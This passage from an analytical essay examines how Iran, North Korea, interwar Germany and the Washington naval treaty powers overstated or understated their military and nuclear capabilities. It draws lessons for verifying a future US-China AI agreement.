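Officials were more explicit in early 2024, during the war in Gaza. In January, a television interviewer asked Mohammad Eslami, Salehi's successor, whether it was time to build nuclear weapons. Eslami answered that Iran did not lack the capability and had already achieved deterrence without breaking any rules. A month later, Salehi compared a bomb to a car and said Iran had made the gearbox and the engine, each for its own purpose.

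By then Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb within weeks, so these remarks were roughly accurate about fissile material. Salehi probably overstated Iran's progress when he described a complete set of parts. American officials said that Iranian research later that year could "shrink the knowledge gap" in building a weapon, which implies that a gap remained.

### Threats that faded as the danger grew

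Until April 2024, Iranian officials often threatened to expand enrichment but mostly left the threat to build a bomb implicit, Brewer explains in an interview, *Iran’s Nuclear Tightrope Between Power and Peril* (2026). They usually cited a religious decree against nuclear weapons by the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. That April, Israel bombed Iran's consulate in Syria, and Iran fired more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel. While Iran waited for Israel's reply, the Revolutionary Guard officer responsible for protecting nuclear sites warned that an Israeli attack on them could make Iran rethink its nuclear doctrine. In May, Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to Khamenei, said a threat to Iran's existence would leave it no choice but to change its doctrine.

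These statements still denied that Iran had a bomb or had decided to build one, but they made its restraint depend on what Israel did. The Arms Control Association (2024) saw them as attempts to use Iran's closeness to a bomb to deter attacks. Brewer calls this "deterrence by proliferation", a term from the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, and says Iran had never tried it so openly.

Over the following months Iran's position collapsed. Israel killed the leaders of Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia Iran relied on to retaliate on its behalf, and destroyed about two-thirds of the militia's rockets and missiles. In late October Israeli aircraft destroyed Iran's best air defences and much of its equipment for making missile fuel. Brewer found very few threats from Iranian officials in the weeks between Iran's second missile attack on 1 October and Israel's reply, which suggests that officials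 did not make more threats when they felt in more danger. Eslami now emphasised how long it would take Iran to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would require a vote in parliament, approval by another council and a 90-day period for negotiations.

Iran's capability grew throughout, as its stock of enriched uranium rose and it installed better centrifuges. From about March 2024, American and Israeli intelligence detected computer modelling, metallurgy and work on explosives that would be useful for a weapon. By July, the American agencies had stopped saying that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device. Late that year or early in 2025, Iran reportedly began to explore a cruder design that it could build faster.

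Iran's official claims thus became more modest as the country moved closer to a bomb. A foreign analyst who judged the programme by the tone of Iranian statements would have wrongly concluded that Iran was moving further from one.

### Since the June 2025 strikes

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment plant in a secure place. It declared the plant, at Isfahan, to the IAEA the same day, so the facility was both a threat to Iran's critics and a disclosure to inspectors. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) recounts that inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. Inspectors have never seen the plant, and the IAEA does not know exactly where it is or whether it holds nuclear material.

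The United States joined the 12-day campaign, which destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% beforehand, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Brewer says the stock survived in tunnels too deep for American bombs to reach. Inspectors have not been able to confirm this.

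On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Khamenei. In June the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and the IAEA expected to return, Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported. But Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. By mid-November the only place they had inspected since June 2025 was the undamaged power station at Bushehr. At the IAEA's board meeting that month, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and of failing to account for its highly enriched uranium (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

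Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was publicly threatening its nuclear sites. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, also suggested that requests for access might be a way to assess how well American weapons had worked (Stephen N R, in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*). Whatever his motive, the concern is reasonable. The United States could use a report on which tunnels had collapsed to choose its next bombs, and would have a target if inspectors confirmed that the uranium was still there. Washington was also offering up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, which gave Iran another reason to worry about leaks.

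Rahman (2026) reports in *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* that Eslami describes the exclusion of inspectors as a wartime security measure unrelated to secrecy. Eslami also demands that the IAEA condemn the attacks before it asks to inspect the sites, though a condemnation would do little to protect the sites from bombing. Iran may be using access to bargain, or it may value the doubt about its uranium, and its behaviour so far does not show which.

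Iranian officials talk as though they still control the country's stock of enriched uranium. The head of Iran's national security council has said that Iran will not send it abroad under any deal with Washington (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). On 15 November 2026 Mohammad Javad Larijani, a former judiciary official and adviser to the supreme leader, said Iran still needed the uranium and might enrich to 90% for propulsion, adding that this need not mean a bomb. Some navies run reactors on such fuel, but Iran has no nuclear-powered vessel. Although Larijani's remark was not an official decision, it follows the old pattern of claiming the ability and denying the weapon.

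In late September Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi again called 60% enrichment peaceful. Vedomosti's *Арагчи* (2026) reported the remark in the present tense, as something Iran was still doing. That is an overstatement if Iran has no working plant, and if it does have one, it is enriching where no inspector can see. Eslami's claim in November that Iran's nuclear progress is "unstoppable", reported in state broadcaster Press TV's *AEOI chief says Iran’s nuclear technology progress cannot be stopped* (2026), is too vague to check. For the first time since 2003, outsiders have almost no counts against which to check Iranian claims about enrichment.

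### Did advertised latency deter anyone?

For a few months it probably did. American officials feared that a formal censure at the IAEA would lead Iran to expand its programme. Washington held back from seeking one in November 2023 and March 2024, and persuaded its European allies, who favoured a censure, to do the same. It also waited through 19 attacks on American forces by Iranian-backed groups before responding.

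But the United States was easy to deter this way because it already wanted to avoid a regional war. Its restraint ended after an Iran-backed militia killed three American soldiers in January 2024, and American forces struck 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. In June the IAEA's board censured Iran, with American support. European governments were by then ready to pursue the censure without the United States, and Brewer thinks Iran's talk of building a bomb also made Washington more willing to join them.

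Israel is the harder test of whether Iran's threats deterred attack. In April 2024 it answered Iran's barrage by destroying only some air-defence equipment near a nuclear site, and in October it did not strike the enrichment plants. Iranian leaders may have concluded from the April response that their threats worked. Brewer doubts that fear of an Iranian bomb explains the October restraint, and President Biden had publicly opposed an attack on nuclear sites. Israel did attack nuclear sites eight months later.

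Fuhrmann argues that latency can deter when a state is able to make fissile material, has much at stake and does not run a programme unmistakably aimed at a weapon. Brewer thinks Iran arguably met all these conditions, which would make its failure to deter strong evidence against the theory. But it is doubtful that Iran met the last condition, because by late 2024 its officials had talked openly about changing nuclear doctrine and its scientists were doing research useful for a bomb. Fuhrmann could reasonably reply that Iran had made its aims too obvious.

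Grajewski and Panda go further in *The Stunning Failure of Iranian Deterrence* (2026), arguing that Iran's openness helped bring on the attacks. Iran came close enough to a bomb to provoke a preventive attack, but not to deter one. The 2015 agreement had produced regular reports on its centrifuges and uranium stocks, and after the United States withdrew, Iran publicised its own advances. Grajewski and Panda believe the United States and Israel had the confidence to strike partly because they knew almost exactly what they faced. A more secretive Iran would have left them unsure what an attack could destroy.

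The information in those reports may well have helped the attackers, but it is less clear that the boasts did. The Non-Proliferation Treaty would have required Iran to admit inspectors to its declared plants even if its officials had said nothing in public. According to Brewer, the evidence that strongly influenced Israel in 2025 was weapons-related research that Iran had tried to keep secret.

Silence has not protected Israel's other enemies either. Berenji (2025) recalls in *Why Israel’s security doctrine won’t help it achieve strategic stability* that Prime Minister Menachem Begin defended Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor by promising to stop any enemy from developing nuclear weapons. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria had built in secret.

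The attack of February 2026 is also a problem for the argument about openness. Iran had kept its uranium out of inspectors' sight for eight months by then, and doubt about the uranium did not prevent the attack. This is only a partial test, since the strikes largely targeted commanders, air defences, missile sites and airfields.

The timing of the 2025 attack fits Iran's loss of its other defences better than it fits anything Iranian officials said. In the rule of thumb for preventive war, a rival attacks when q × S is greater than C, where q is the chance that the programme is dangerous, S is the harm the rival would suffer from a bomb, and C is the harm it would suffer from attacking. Suppose Israel put S at 100. While Hezbollah's rockets and Iran's air defences were intact, C might have been 40, so Israel would have attacked only if it put q above 40%. If the losses of 2024 cut C to 10,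 any q above 10% would have been enough. Iran's boasts and secret research could both have raised q, but even without them, a level of suspicion that Israel tolerated in 2023 might have led to war in 2025.

Iranian officials made fewer threats as an attack grew more likely, which suggests they feared that threats were becoming dangerous. They may have been wrong about how much their words mattered to Israel.

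### Boasts for bargaining and for home

Some of the boasting may have been meant mainly to gain bargaining power rather than to deter an attack. Volpe quotes a former spokesman for Iran's negotiators, who described a strategy of "turning threats into opportunities" by extracting the greatest possible concessions in return for cooperation. Grajewski and Panda likewise think Iran publicised its advances after 2019 hoping to gain leverage over Washington. A bargainer also needs to show that it can reverse course. Early in 2024, after Western officials had privately warned that Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% was a serious concern, Iran slightly reduced it for the first time, though by too little to affect how fast it could build a bomb.

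Other remarks make more sense as domestic politics. When asked in January 2024 whether Iran should build the bomb, Eslami said the country had already achieved deterrence. He may have meant to frighten Israel, but he was also telling Iranians who wanted a bomb that they did not need one. Brewer thinks at least some of the talk that spring was uncoordinated and reflected a real debate that included moderate conservatives and even some reformists.

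The wording helps somewhat to tell these motives apart. The Revolutionary Guard officer's warning named the attack that would make Iran reconsider, as a deterrent threat has to. A bargaining claim should come with an offer to stop in return for, say, an end to sanctions. Eslami's claim of "unstoppable" progress fits neither pattern and was probably meant to reassure Iranians after two rounds of bombing. But foreign governments hear all of these statements, whoever the intended audience is. Western officials and the head of the IAEA noticed what Eslami and Salehi said on television in 2024.

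The talk may also have changed Iranian policy. In January 2025 American intelligence agencies judged that public discussion of the bomb had "emboldened" its advocates inside the government and that pressure was growing on Khamenei to restart the weapons programme. Iran International reports that Michael Eisenstadt, an American analyst, thought the June 2025 strikes might strengthen those who wanted a bomb, or might make hedging more attractive, because spies and aircraft could easily interrupt an attempt to build one.

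## Hiding first and displaying later: North Korea

Iran usually boasted to its rivals while inspectors were still counting its centrifuges. North Korea, by contrast, tended to declare too little while agreements limited its nuclear work. Once it was outside those agreements, it put its nuclear facilities on display, and at least once it claimed more than it had.

If a government tailors its claims to its audience, we would expect North Korea to have told inspectors one thing and rivals another during the same period. If its claims depend on timing instead, we would expect North Korea to have made modest claims while an agreement was in force and bold ones after it ended, even to the same audience.

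### The missing plutonium of 1992

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, but the safeguards agreement that let inspectors in took effect only in April 1992 (IAEA, 2011). That January, North and South Korea had promised each other not to own plants for enriching uranium or for reprocessing (chemically separating plutonium from used reactor fuel).

On 4 May 1992 North Korea submitted its initial report, the declaration that inspectors would check. The report listed a nearly finished "Radiochemical Laboratory" at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear complex. The laboratory was in fact a reprocessing plant. North Korea said it had separated plutonium there only once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods. It put the total at less than 100 grams, far below the several kilograms needed for a simple bomb. Hans Blix visited that month. According to an IAEA (1993) statement,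 his hosts told him they had learned the technique by separating a few grams in an experiment in the 1970s.

Inspectors could test the date because plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then builds up again. For every 100 atoms of plutonium-241, there are about 5 of americium after one year, about 10 after two and about 16 after three. If North Korea had separated all its plutonium in 1990, samples from 1992 should all have had a ratio of about 10 to 100. IAEA analysts instead found evidence that it had separated plutonium several times.

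The declared plutonium also failed to match the declared waste. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* explains that this mismatch suggested North Korea had undeclared plutonium. The inspectors could not tell from their samples whether the amount was grams or kilograms. To find out, they asked to see two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, and North Korea refused. In February 1993 Blix demanded a special inspection. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, though it suspended the decision in June.

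A year later North Korea unloaded the reactor's fuel without letting inspectors set aside the rods that would have revealed the reactor's history. American intelligence agencies judged that the country might already have enough plutonium for one or two bombs. If they were right and each bomb needed about 5 kg, the 1992 figure was too low by a factor of at least 50. Nobody outside North Korea has established the true amount, and the IAEA (2022) still could not say whether the country's declarations were correct or complete.

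### The enrichment dispute of 2002

In October 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium facilities in return for fuel oil and two modern reactors. The deal, called the Agreed Framework, was valuable even though North Korea had still not explained its 1992 declaration, because it halted work on a larger reactor that could have made 40 to 50 kg of plutonium a year, enough for five to ten warheads.

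North Korea was also buying technology to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, later wrote that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had supplied North Korea with nearly two dozen centrifuges. In October 2002 an American envoy, James Kelly, told officials in Pyongyang that Washington knew about an enrichment programme. Kelly's delegation thought that a senior diplomat, Kang Sok Ju, had admitted it existed. North Korea replied that Kang had asserted only a right to nuclear weapons, and for years it denied having an enrichment programme.

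This time inspectors had no declared figure to test. The CIA told Congress in November 2002 that North Korea was building a plant able to make enough uranium for two or more bombs a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. By 2007 American officials had only moderate confidence that enrichment on that scale was under way. After the intelligence failure in Iraq, many outsiders thought North Korea's denial might be true.

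The dispute ended the Agreed Framework. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments, and in December 2002 North Korea disabled the monitoring equipment at Yongbyon and expelled the inspectors. The IAEA had warned that restarting the frozen facilities would "greatly complicate" its efforts to check North Korea's 1992 declaration. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003.

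### What the 2008 declaration left out

Talks with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea led to a new deal in 2007. North Korea promised to disable Yongbyon and give a "complete and correct" declaration of all its nuclear programmes. It delivered the declaration, about 60 pages long, to China on 26 June 2008, six months late.

The declaration was confidential, but press accounts put the declared plutonium at between 30 and nearly 40 kg. American estimates mostly ran from 30 to 50 kg, so the figure may have been about right or somewhat low. More seriously, North Korea did not declare how many bombs it had or where it made them. It addressed enrichment and its suspected help with the Syrian reactor that Israel bombed only in a separate document, where it acknowledged American concerns without confirming them.

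North Korea's own records cast doubt on its denial that it was enriching uranium. It had given American officials more than 18,000 pages of operating records to support its plutonium figure, and American laboratories found traces of highly enriched uranium on them. The laboratories had earlier found similar traces on aluminium that North Korea supplied to show that it had not used some imported tubes for centrifuges. Iraq had withheld its missile-propellant records to avoid this kind of accidental disclosure. The traces did not prove that North Korea had an enrichment plant, since they could have arrived on equipment from Pakistan.

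The talks broke down in December 2008, largely because North Korea would not promise in writing to let inspectors take samples, the method they had used to catch it in 1992. North Korea expelled the inspectors again in April 2009, and none have returned since.

### The displays to Siegfried Hecker

In January 2004, a year after North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, officials at Yongbyon handed a sealed jar to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. They said it contained 200 grams of plutonium metal, and they wanted him to tell Washington that they had a nuclear deterrent. Hecker thought the metal was probably plutonium but pointed out that it did not prove they could build a bomb. On the same trip, a vice foreign minister insisted that North Korea had no uranium enrichment programme, no equipment for one and no scientists trained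 in the work.

In June 2009, after the UN Security Council punished it for a second nuclear test, North Korea announced that it would enrich uranium after all. On 12 November 2010 it showed Hecker and two colleagues from Stanford University a modern centrifuge hall at Yongbyon. Through windows, the visitors looked down on long rows of centrifuges. Their hosts said there were 2,000 in six cascades (groups of linked centrifuges that enrich uranium in stages). They also said construction had begun in April 2009.

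The hosts said the plant had a capacity of 8,000 separative work units (a measure of enrichment effort) a year. That is four units per machine, which was believable for centrifuges of that type. Hecker calculated that the plant could make about two tonnes of low-enriched reactor fuel a year or, if North Korea rearranged it, up to 40 kg of highly enriched uranium. He could not confirm that the machines were running.

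Hecker also doubted that anyone could have built such a hall in 19 months without years of earlier work elsewhere. The display was therefore the best evidence so far that North Korea's previous denials were false. The officials still played down the plant's purpose, saying it would fuel a small power reactor. By 2015 North Korea was openly linking Yongbyon to its weapons, in an announcement that covered all the facilities there, including the enrichment plant (IAEA, 2018).

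### The "hydrogen bomb" of January 2016

On 6 January 2016, North Korean state media said the country had tested a hydrogen bomb with complete success. A hydrogen bomb gets much of its power from fusing light atoms and can be far more destructive than a bomb that only splits heavy ones. Seismologists abroad recorded the shock within minutes, and the US Geological Survey put its magnitude at 5.1.

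A common rule of thumb for explosions in hard rock is

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons).

A magnitude of 5.1 gives a yield of about 7 kilotons, roughly half that of the Hiroshima bomb. South Korea's intelligence service estimated 6 kilotons. A yield of 100 kilotons would have produced a magnitude of about 6. The conversion from magnitude to yield depends on the rock, and a deeper explosion gives a weaker signal, so the true yield could have been twice as high, but probably not ten times as high. North Korea's previous test, in 2013, had been about as strong, and North Korea had not called it a hydrogen bomb.

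The estimates do not completely refute the claim. A small yield could come from an ordinary bomb "boosted" with a little fusion fuel, or from a full hydrogen bomb that partly failed. But North Korea had announced a complete success, so it almost certainly overstated what it had done.

North Korea again announced a hydrogen bomb test in September 2017. Measured magnitudes were between 6.1 and 6.3, which correspond to about 160 to 290 kilotons under the same rule, and most foreign experts accepted that the device was either a hydrogen bomb or nearly as powerful as one. Much the same claim that had been exaggerated in 2016 was therefore about right 20 months later. Iran's April 2007 claim to have 3,000 centrifuges running had come true even faster.

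Perhaps the bluff was meant mainly for North Koreans. Foreign seismologists could check the claim the same day, but few North Koreans could have learned the results, and Kim Jong Un was about to hold the ruling party's first congress in 36 years.

### The offer in Hanoi

Kim stopped nuclear and long-range missile tests in 2018 and began meeting President Trump. At their summit in Hanoi in February 2019, North Korea offered to dismantle Yongbyon if the UN lifted the sanctions that most harmed the North's civilian economy. Trump refused. He said afterwards that the Americans had raised another site and that the North Koreans seemed surprised the Americans knew about it.

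Seven months earlier, American researchers had publicly identified a suspected enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang, which North Korea had never declared. Some analysts thought for years that it only made centrifuge parts, but the IAEA now treats it as an enrichment site. Nothing in the Hanoi offer was false, because North Korea did propose to give up Yongbyon, which it calls "the heart" of its nuclear programme, according to ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). But if Washington had accepted the offer believing that Yongbyon was the only source of bomb fuel, it would have expected production to end when it would only have fallen.

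### Photographs and satellites

In September 2024 state media published the first photographs of Kim inside an enrichment plant. He visited another plant in January 2025 and a third on 3 June 2026. CBS News' *North Korea announces opening of new nuclear facility* (2026) reports his claim at the third plant that the country's capacity to make weapons-grade material had more than doubled in five years. State media did not give the plant's location. Kim also told a meeting there that "we have updated the digits that are critical for our nuclear activities", according to the North Korea Times, but he did not publish them, and the papers on the table in front of him were blurred in the photographs.

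Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says* (2026) reports that IAEA analysts still identified the building by comparing the photographs with satellite images taken during construction, and that it is a new two-storey plant at Yongbyon with room for up to 28 cascades. The analysts had been watching it for some time. According to The Korea Daily's *North Korea may be expanding uranium enrichment, international atomic watchdog warns*, construction began in December and the exterior was complete by the following May, about a year before Kim's visit. The satellite images could not show the interior, but the photographs showed centrifuges on both floors.

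A display like this raises foreign estimates of the least a state can do, but does much less to establish the most it could do. Twenty-eight cascades is an upper limit for one building, and there may be other buildings nobody has found. North Korea is believed to enrich uranium at Yongbyon, Kangson and Kusong, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026), while a South Korean minister spoke in 2025 of four plants running every day. The counts would agree if the minister was counting two plants at Yongbyon.

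Kim's claim that capacity has more than doubled is plausible. The hall that Hecker saw held six cascades, and North Korea doubled the hall's size in 2013. If the new building is full and working, it could hold more than twice as many cascades as the enlarged hall. The IAEA also found signs that an annex at Kangson began operating in January 2026. But outsiders do not know how much Kangson was producing five years ago, how efficient the new machines are or how many of them are running, so they cannot verify the claim.

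In September 2026, work began on another extension to the original Yongbyon hall. Zwirko (2026), in *North Korea expanding uranium enrichment facility at Yongbyon*, used commercial satellite images to report the work on 29 September, less than three weeks after it started. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the agency's board on 18 November that the exterior had been complete since late October.

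A week later Kim toured two factories for nuclear material, one newly opened and one being expanded. Newsday's *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026) describes photographs of dense rows of apparent centrifuges and halls of what looked like warheads, some of them blurred. North Korea again withheld the locations. If the factory being expanded was the one at Yongbyon, foreigners had already studied the outside of the building for two months before Kim showed them the inside.

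This resembles what Green and Long describe for American stealth aircraft, and it leaves the IAEA unable to answer the most important questions. Hiroshima for Peace quotes the agency as acknowledging in 2022 that, without access, it could not confirm whether the facilities were operating or what they were for.

### Does timing explain the pattern?

| Date | Claim or display | Main audience | Agreement in force? | Direction of error |
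|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1992 | Under 100 g of plutonium, separated once | IAEA inspectors | Yes | Too low |
| October 2002 | No enrichment programme | United States | Yes, but collapsing | Too low |
| January 2004 | 200 g of plutonium in a jar | United States, through Hecker | No | Probably accurate |
| January 2004 | No enrichment programme | United States, through Hecker | No, but talks under way | Too low |
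| June 2008 | Plutonium, with weapons and enrichment left out | Five governments in the talks | Yes | Too low, by omission |
| November 2010 | 2,000 centrifuges for reactor fuel | United States, through Hecker | No | About right on equipment, probably too modest on purpose |
| January 2016 | Hydrogen bomb | Rivals and North Koreans | No | Too high |
| September 2017 | Hydrogen bomb | Rivals and North Koreans | No | About right |
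| February 2019 | Offer of Yongbyon, with Kangson left out | United States | No, but talks under way | Too low, by omission |
| June 2026 | Capacity more than doubled in five years | Rivals, North Koreans and perhaps China | No | Unknown, but plausible |

Audience does not explain these claims well, because the United States was a main audience for both kinds. In June 2008 North Korea would not admit to Washington that it had an enrichment programme, and 29 months later it showed an American scientist a hall full of centrifuges. Claims made to inspectors are a poorer test of whether audience mattered, because inspectors were in the country only under agreements and never heard what North Korea would have told them without one.

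However, the simplest version of the timing hypothesis does not fit every row. In January 2004 North Korea was outside every nuclear agreement, yet it still denied enrichment while showing visitors its plutonium. No agreement was in force in 2019 either. In both cases, as in 1992 and 2008, North Korea was bargaining over limits or expected to be. It tended to hide whatever it might have to give up if it did not think others could prove it existed. Its plutonium was no secret by 2004, because inspectors had guarded the used fuel until a year earlier. Iraq similarly admitted what it thought its opponents already knew. If Kang did confess to enrichment in 2002, that would be an exception, though North Korea soon retracted the confession.

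Farrell and Gibbons' model suggests why North Korea then turned to displays instead of bolder statements. A state that has left an agreement no longer gains anything from inspectors' clearance, so the inspectors, who are the second audience, no longer restrain what it claims. Rivals then have no reason to believe its statements, and it has to show them something, such as a working plant or an explosion. The displays also bring little further punishment. UN resolutions already ban the whole programme, and North Korea's diplomats in Vienna say that the IAEA has "no legal right" to interfere.

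The audience still seems to affect what North Korea displays and when. Moon Seong Mook, a South Korean analyst quoted by Newsday, thinks Kim used the November visit to tell Trump, who had just offered to meet him, not to raise denuclearisation. The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo interpreted the June visit as an attempt to cement the country's nuclear status before a possible visit by Xi Jinping. Zwirko's *Kim Jong Un inspects nuke facilities, says not seeking 'recognition' from anyone* (2026) reports that Kim rejected the idea that North Korea wants "recognition" from anyone. Xinhua's *Top DPRK leader inspects nuclear materials production sites* (2026) presents the November tour as a review of the year's production, which fits Moon's other suggestion, that Kim was preparing for a party conference. Kim has a reason to look strong to all these audiences, and no inspectors remain for whom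 he might play down his programme.

Another explanation is that North Korea displayed its capabilities once it had them. It could not have shown Hecker a large centrifuge hall in 1992, and its claim to a hydrogen bomb became believable only when its bombs improved. The 2026 displays also came while its nuclear program was growing. That spring, Grossi told reporters in Seoul that the IAEA had confirmed "a rapid increase in the operations" of the Yongbyon reactor, according to The Express Tribune.

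Technical progress limited how early North Korea could honestly display a capability. But it does not explain why North Korea denied things it already had, such as the extra plutonium in 1992 or its enrichment work in 2008, or why it claimed a capability in January 2016 that it did not yet have. Neither explanation easily accounts for the 14-year gap between the Hecker visit and the photographs of 2024. North Korea had a working plant to photograph throughout, and for most of that time it was neither bound by an agreement nor seriously negotiating one.

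Fear of attack is harder to separate from timing. North Korea was most secretive when it was weakest, and in 1994 the United States drew up plans to bomb Yongbyon. A finished arsenal would make a preventive attack far more dangerous for the attacker, which would make displays safer. Germany followed a similar sequence in the 1930s, rearming in secret before announcing its new forces. But North Korea had tested a bomb by 2008, when it left enrichment out of its declaration, and had probably tested a hydrogen bomb by 2019, when it kept quiet about Kangson. In both years it was better able to deter an attack than in 2004, when it showed Hecker its plutonium.

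## Rival great powers inside arms treaties

Iraq, Iran and North Korea all faced opponents strong enough to bomb or invade them. An AI agreement would probably first bind the United States and China, which are much more evenly matched. Great powers have also misstated their strength to each other under arms treaties. Whether they overstated or understated it depended heavily on how the treaty calculated what each could keep.

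### Germany's air force

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having an air force, and Allied inspectors stayed in the country until January 1927. Gordon's *Long Term Deception* (2018) draws on the work of Barton Whaley, a scholar of deception, who divided Germany's conduct between the wars into three phases: evading the inspectors until 1926, rearming in secret until 1935, and bluffing until 1939.

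Germany's early evasions were elaborate. The aircraft maker Anthony Fokker smuggled 120 fighters to the Netherlands by train, but left a few behind for inspectors to find so that they would not suspect any were missing. After a secret agreement with the Soviet Union in 1922, German pilots trained there at Lipetsk, beyond the inspectors' reach. The defence ministry padded its public budget for parts and labour and spent the surplus on the hidden programmes. The inspectors said in their final report that Germany had never intended to disarm, but the British and French governments took little notice.

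Hitler had good reason to keep hiding the programme when he took power in 1933. He told his generals that France would soon attack if it had any statesmen, according to *The Luftwaffe*, a history of the German air force. Robert Knauss, of the airline Lufthansa, proposed deterring France and Poland with 400 four-engine bombers while Germany rearmed. German industry could not build them, and its first production programme came to barely 1,000 aircraft, most of them trainers.

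On 16 March 1935 Hitler renounced the Versailles limits, and three days later a fighter wing flew over Berlin in the new air force's first public display (*Airpower in 20th Century*). Later that month he told the British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, that Germany had reached parity with Britain in the air. Simon repeated the claim to Parliament on 3 April (Hansard 1935). Hitler had postponed their meeting, not cancelled it as Gordon writes.

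Hitler's claim was almost certainly too high. Britain had 1,015 first-line aircraft in May 1935, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard. Germany had 1,888 aircraft of all types that March, according to the British Air Ministry's post-war history of the Luftwaffe. Even if half of these had been combat aircraft in working squadrons, Germany would have had only about 940, and the true share was probably much smaller. But Hitler had spoken only "in general terms", and his claim would look better if compared with only the aircraft based in Britain, since many British squadrons were overseas.

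The vagueness made the claim hard to refute. When an MP complained that the claim completely contradicted recent official figures, the air minister's deputy, Sir Philip Sassoon, replied that precise numbers were very difficult to get (Hansard's *Great Britain and Germany air strength*).

The German air force then put on displays to support the boast. It painted transport aircraft to look like new bombers and flew them in large formations, alongside fighters that still lacked suitable weapons. It also showed off a very fast, hand-built version of the Do 17 bomber that could not be mass-produced. The American aviator Charles Lindbergh toured German plants and told Allied officials that fighting Germany would be foolhardy. According to Gordon, Neville Chamberlain took this assessment to the Munich conference in 1938.

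Soon after Munich, Hermann Göring's newspaper said Germany had 3,000 front-line aircraft at the time of the conference (Papers Past's *Hitler's War Fleet*). Historians have since arrived at a similar total, so production had largely caught up with the boast, as it did with North Korea's hydrogen bomb. But only a little over half of the aircraft were ready to fight.

Gordon observes that British officials accepted low estimates of German air strength for years, then came to accept inflated ones within a few months. The low estimates may have lasted partly because they were convenient. The analyst Roberta Wohlstetter suggested that higher estimates would have required the government to do something it did not want to do.

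Germany switched from hiding its air strength to boasting about it as the treaty limits ended, but Hitler may also have had a new limit in mind. In May 1935 he declared that Germany would stop at parity with each of the other Western powers, and the British government said this confirmed the basis of its own air plans (Hansard's *Defence Policy* (1935)). If Britain believed that Germany already had parity, it could hardly object to Germany building the aircraft needed to reach that level. But the boast also had a drawback for Germany, because Britain announced a two-year expansion of the Royal Air Force that same month and had about 1,180 first-line aircraft by December.

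### The battleship Mutsu and the baseline

The Washington naval conference, which opened in November 1921, is a clearer case of governments arguing over their strength just before a treaty fixed it. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), scrap many of those they had, and keep the remaining tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3.

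Hughes did not base the ratio on what each country needed. In the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, a telegram from that month, he explained that he had taken existing strength as the baseline, with an allowance for ships under construction. A press report in Papers Past's *The Naval Ratio* gives the method. A half-finished ship counted as half its size, so

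counted strength = finished tonnage + (planned tonnage × fraction complete), with the second term added up over every unfinished ship.

Suppose a navy has 500,000 tons afloat and is building another 100,000. If the new ships are half finished, its strength counts as 550,000 tons. If it can persuade the other powers that the ships are 80% finished, the count rises to 580,000, and its permitted share of the total should rise too. The Americans estimated that Japan's strength was closer to 50% of their own than to 60%, and called their offer generous. Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, wanted slightly more than 60%.

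The sharpest dispute was over the battleship Mutsu, which Hughes had listed for scrapping because it was unfinished. Japanese newspapers replied, correctly, that the navy had already commissioned it, in a ceremony 19 days before Hughes spoke. A December report in Papers Past's *Smaller Navies* still described the ship as 98% complete. If so, Japan was overstating its progress by 2%, or roughly 650 tons of a ship of nearly 33,000. This would hardly have mattered under the proportional count. But the final treaty named the ships each country could keep and required the destruction of the rest, so the last 2% could decide whether Japan kept the Mutsu.

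Japan kept the battleship Mutsu, and the United States and Britain demanded compensation. Austen Chamberlain told Parliament that Mutsu gave Japan two ships of the latest design, so the United States insisted on completing two more of its own and Britain had to build two to maintain the ratio (Hansard, 1922). Japan therefore gained a battleship but little or no relative strength. The other governments knew roughly how complete the ship was, but Japan hid its speed, which foreign navies put at about 23 knots when it was more than 26.

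Britain may have inflated its own baseline more boldly. It ordered four huge battlecruisers a few weeks before the conference, and later counted all four among the ships it was giving up, though none had been built. Navy General Board, a naval history site, describes the orders as bargaining counters that the Treasury never intended to pay for. Other historians think the Admiralty wanted to build the ships. Both views could be right, because the Admiralty did not control the money.

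Under the baseline effect, a country gains by claiming to have more when negotiators are about to base each country's allowance on what it already has. If a treaty let each country keep a fixed share of its existing AI chips, for example, State A would want to count chips it had ordered but not yet installed.

### Cruisers and battleships under a cap

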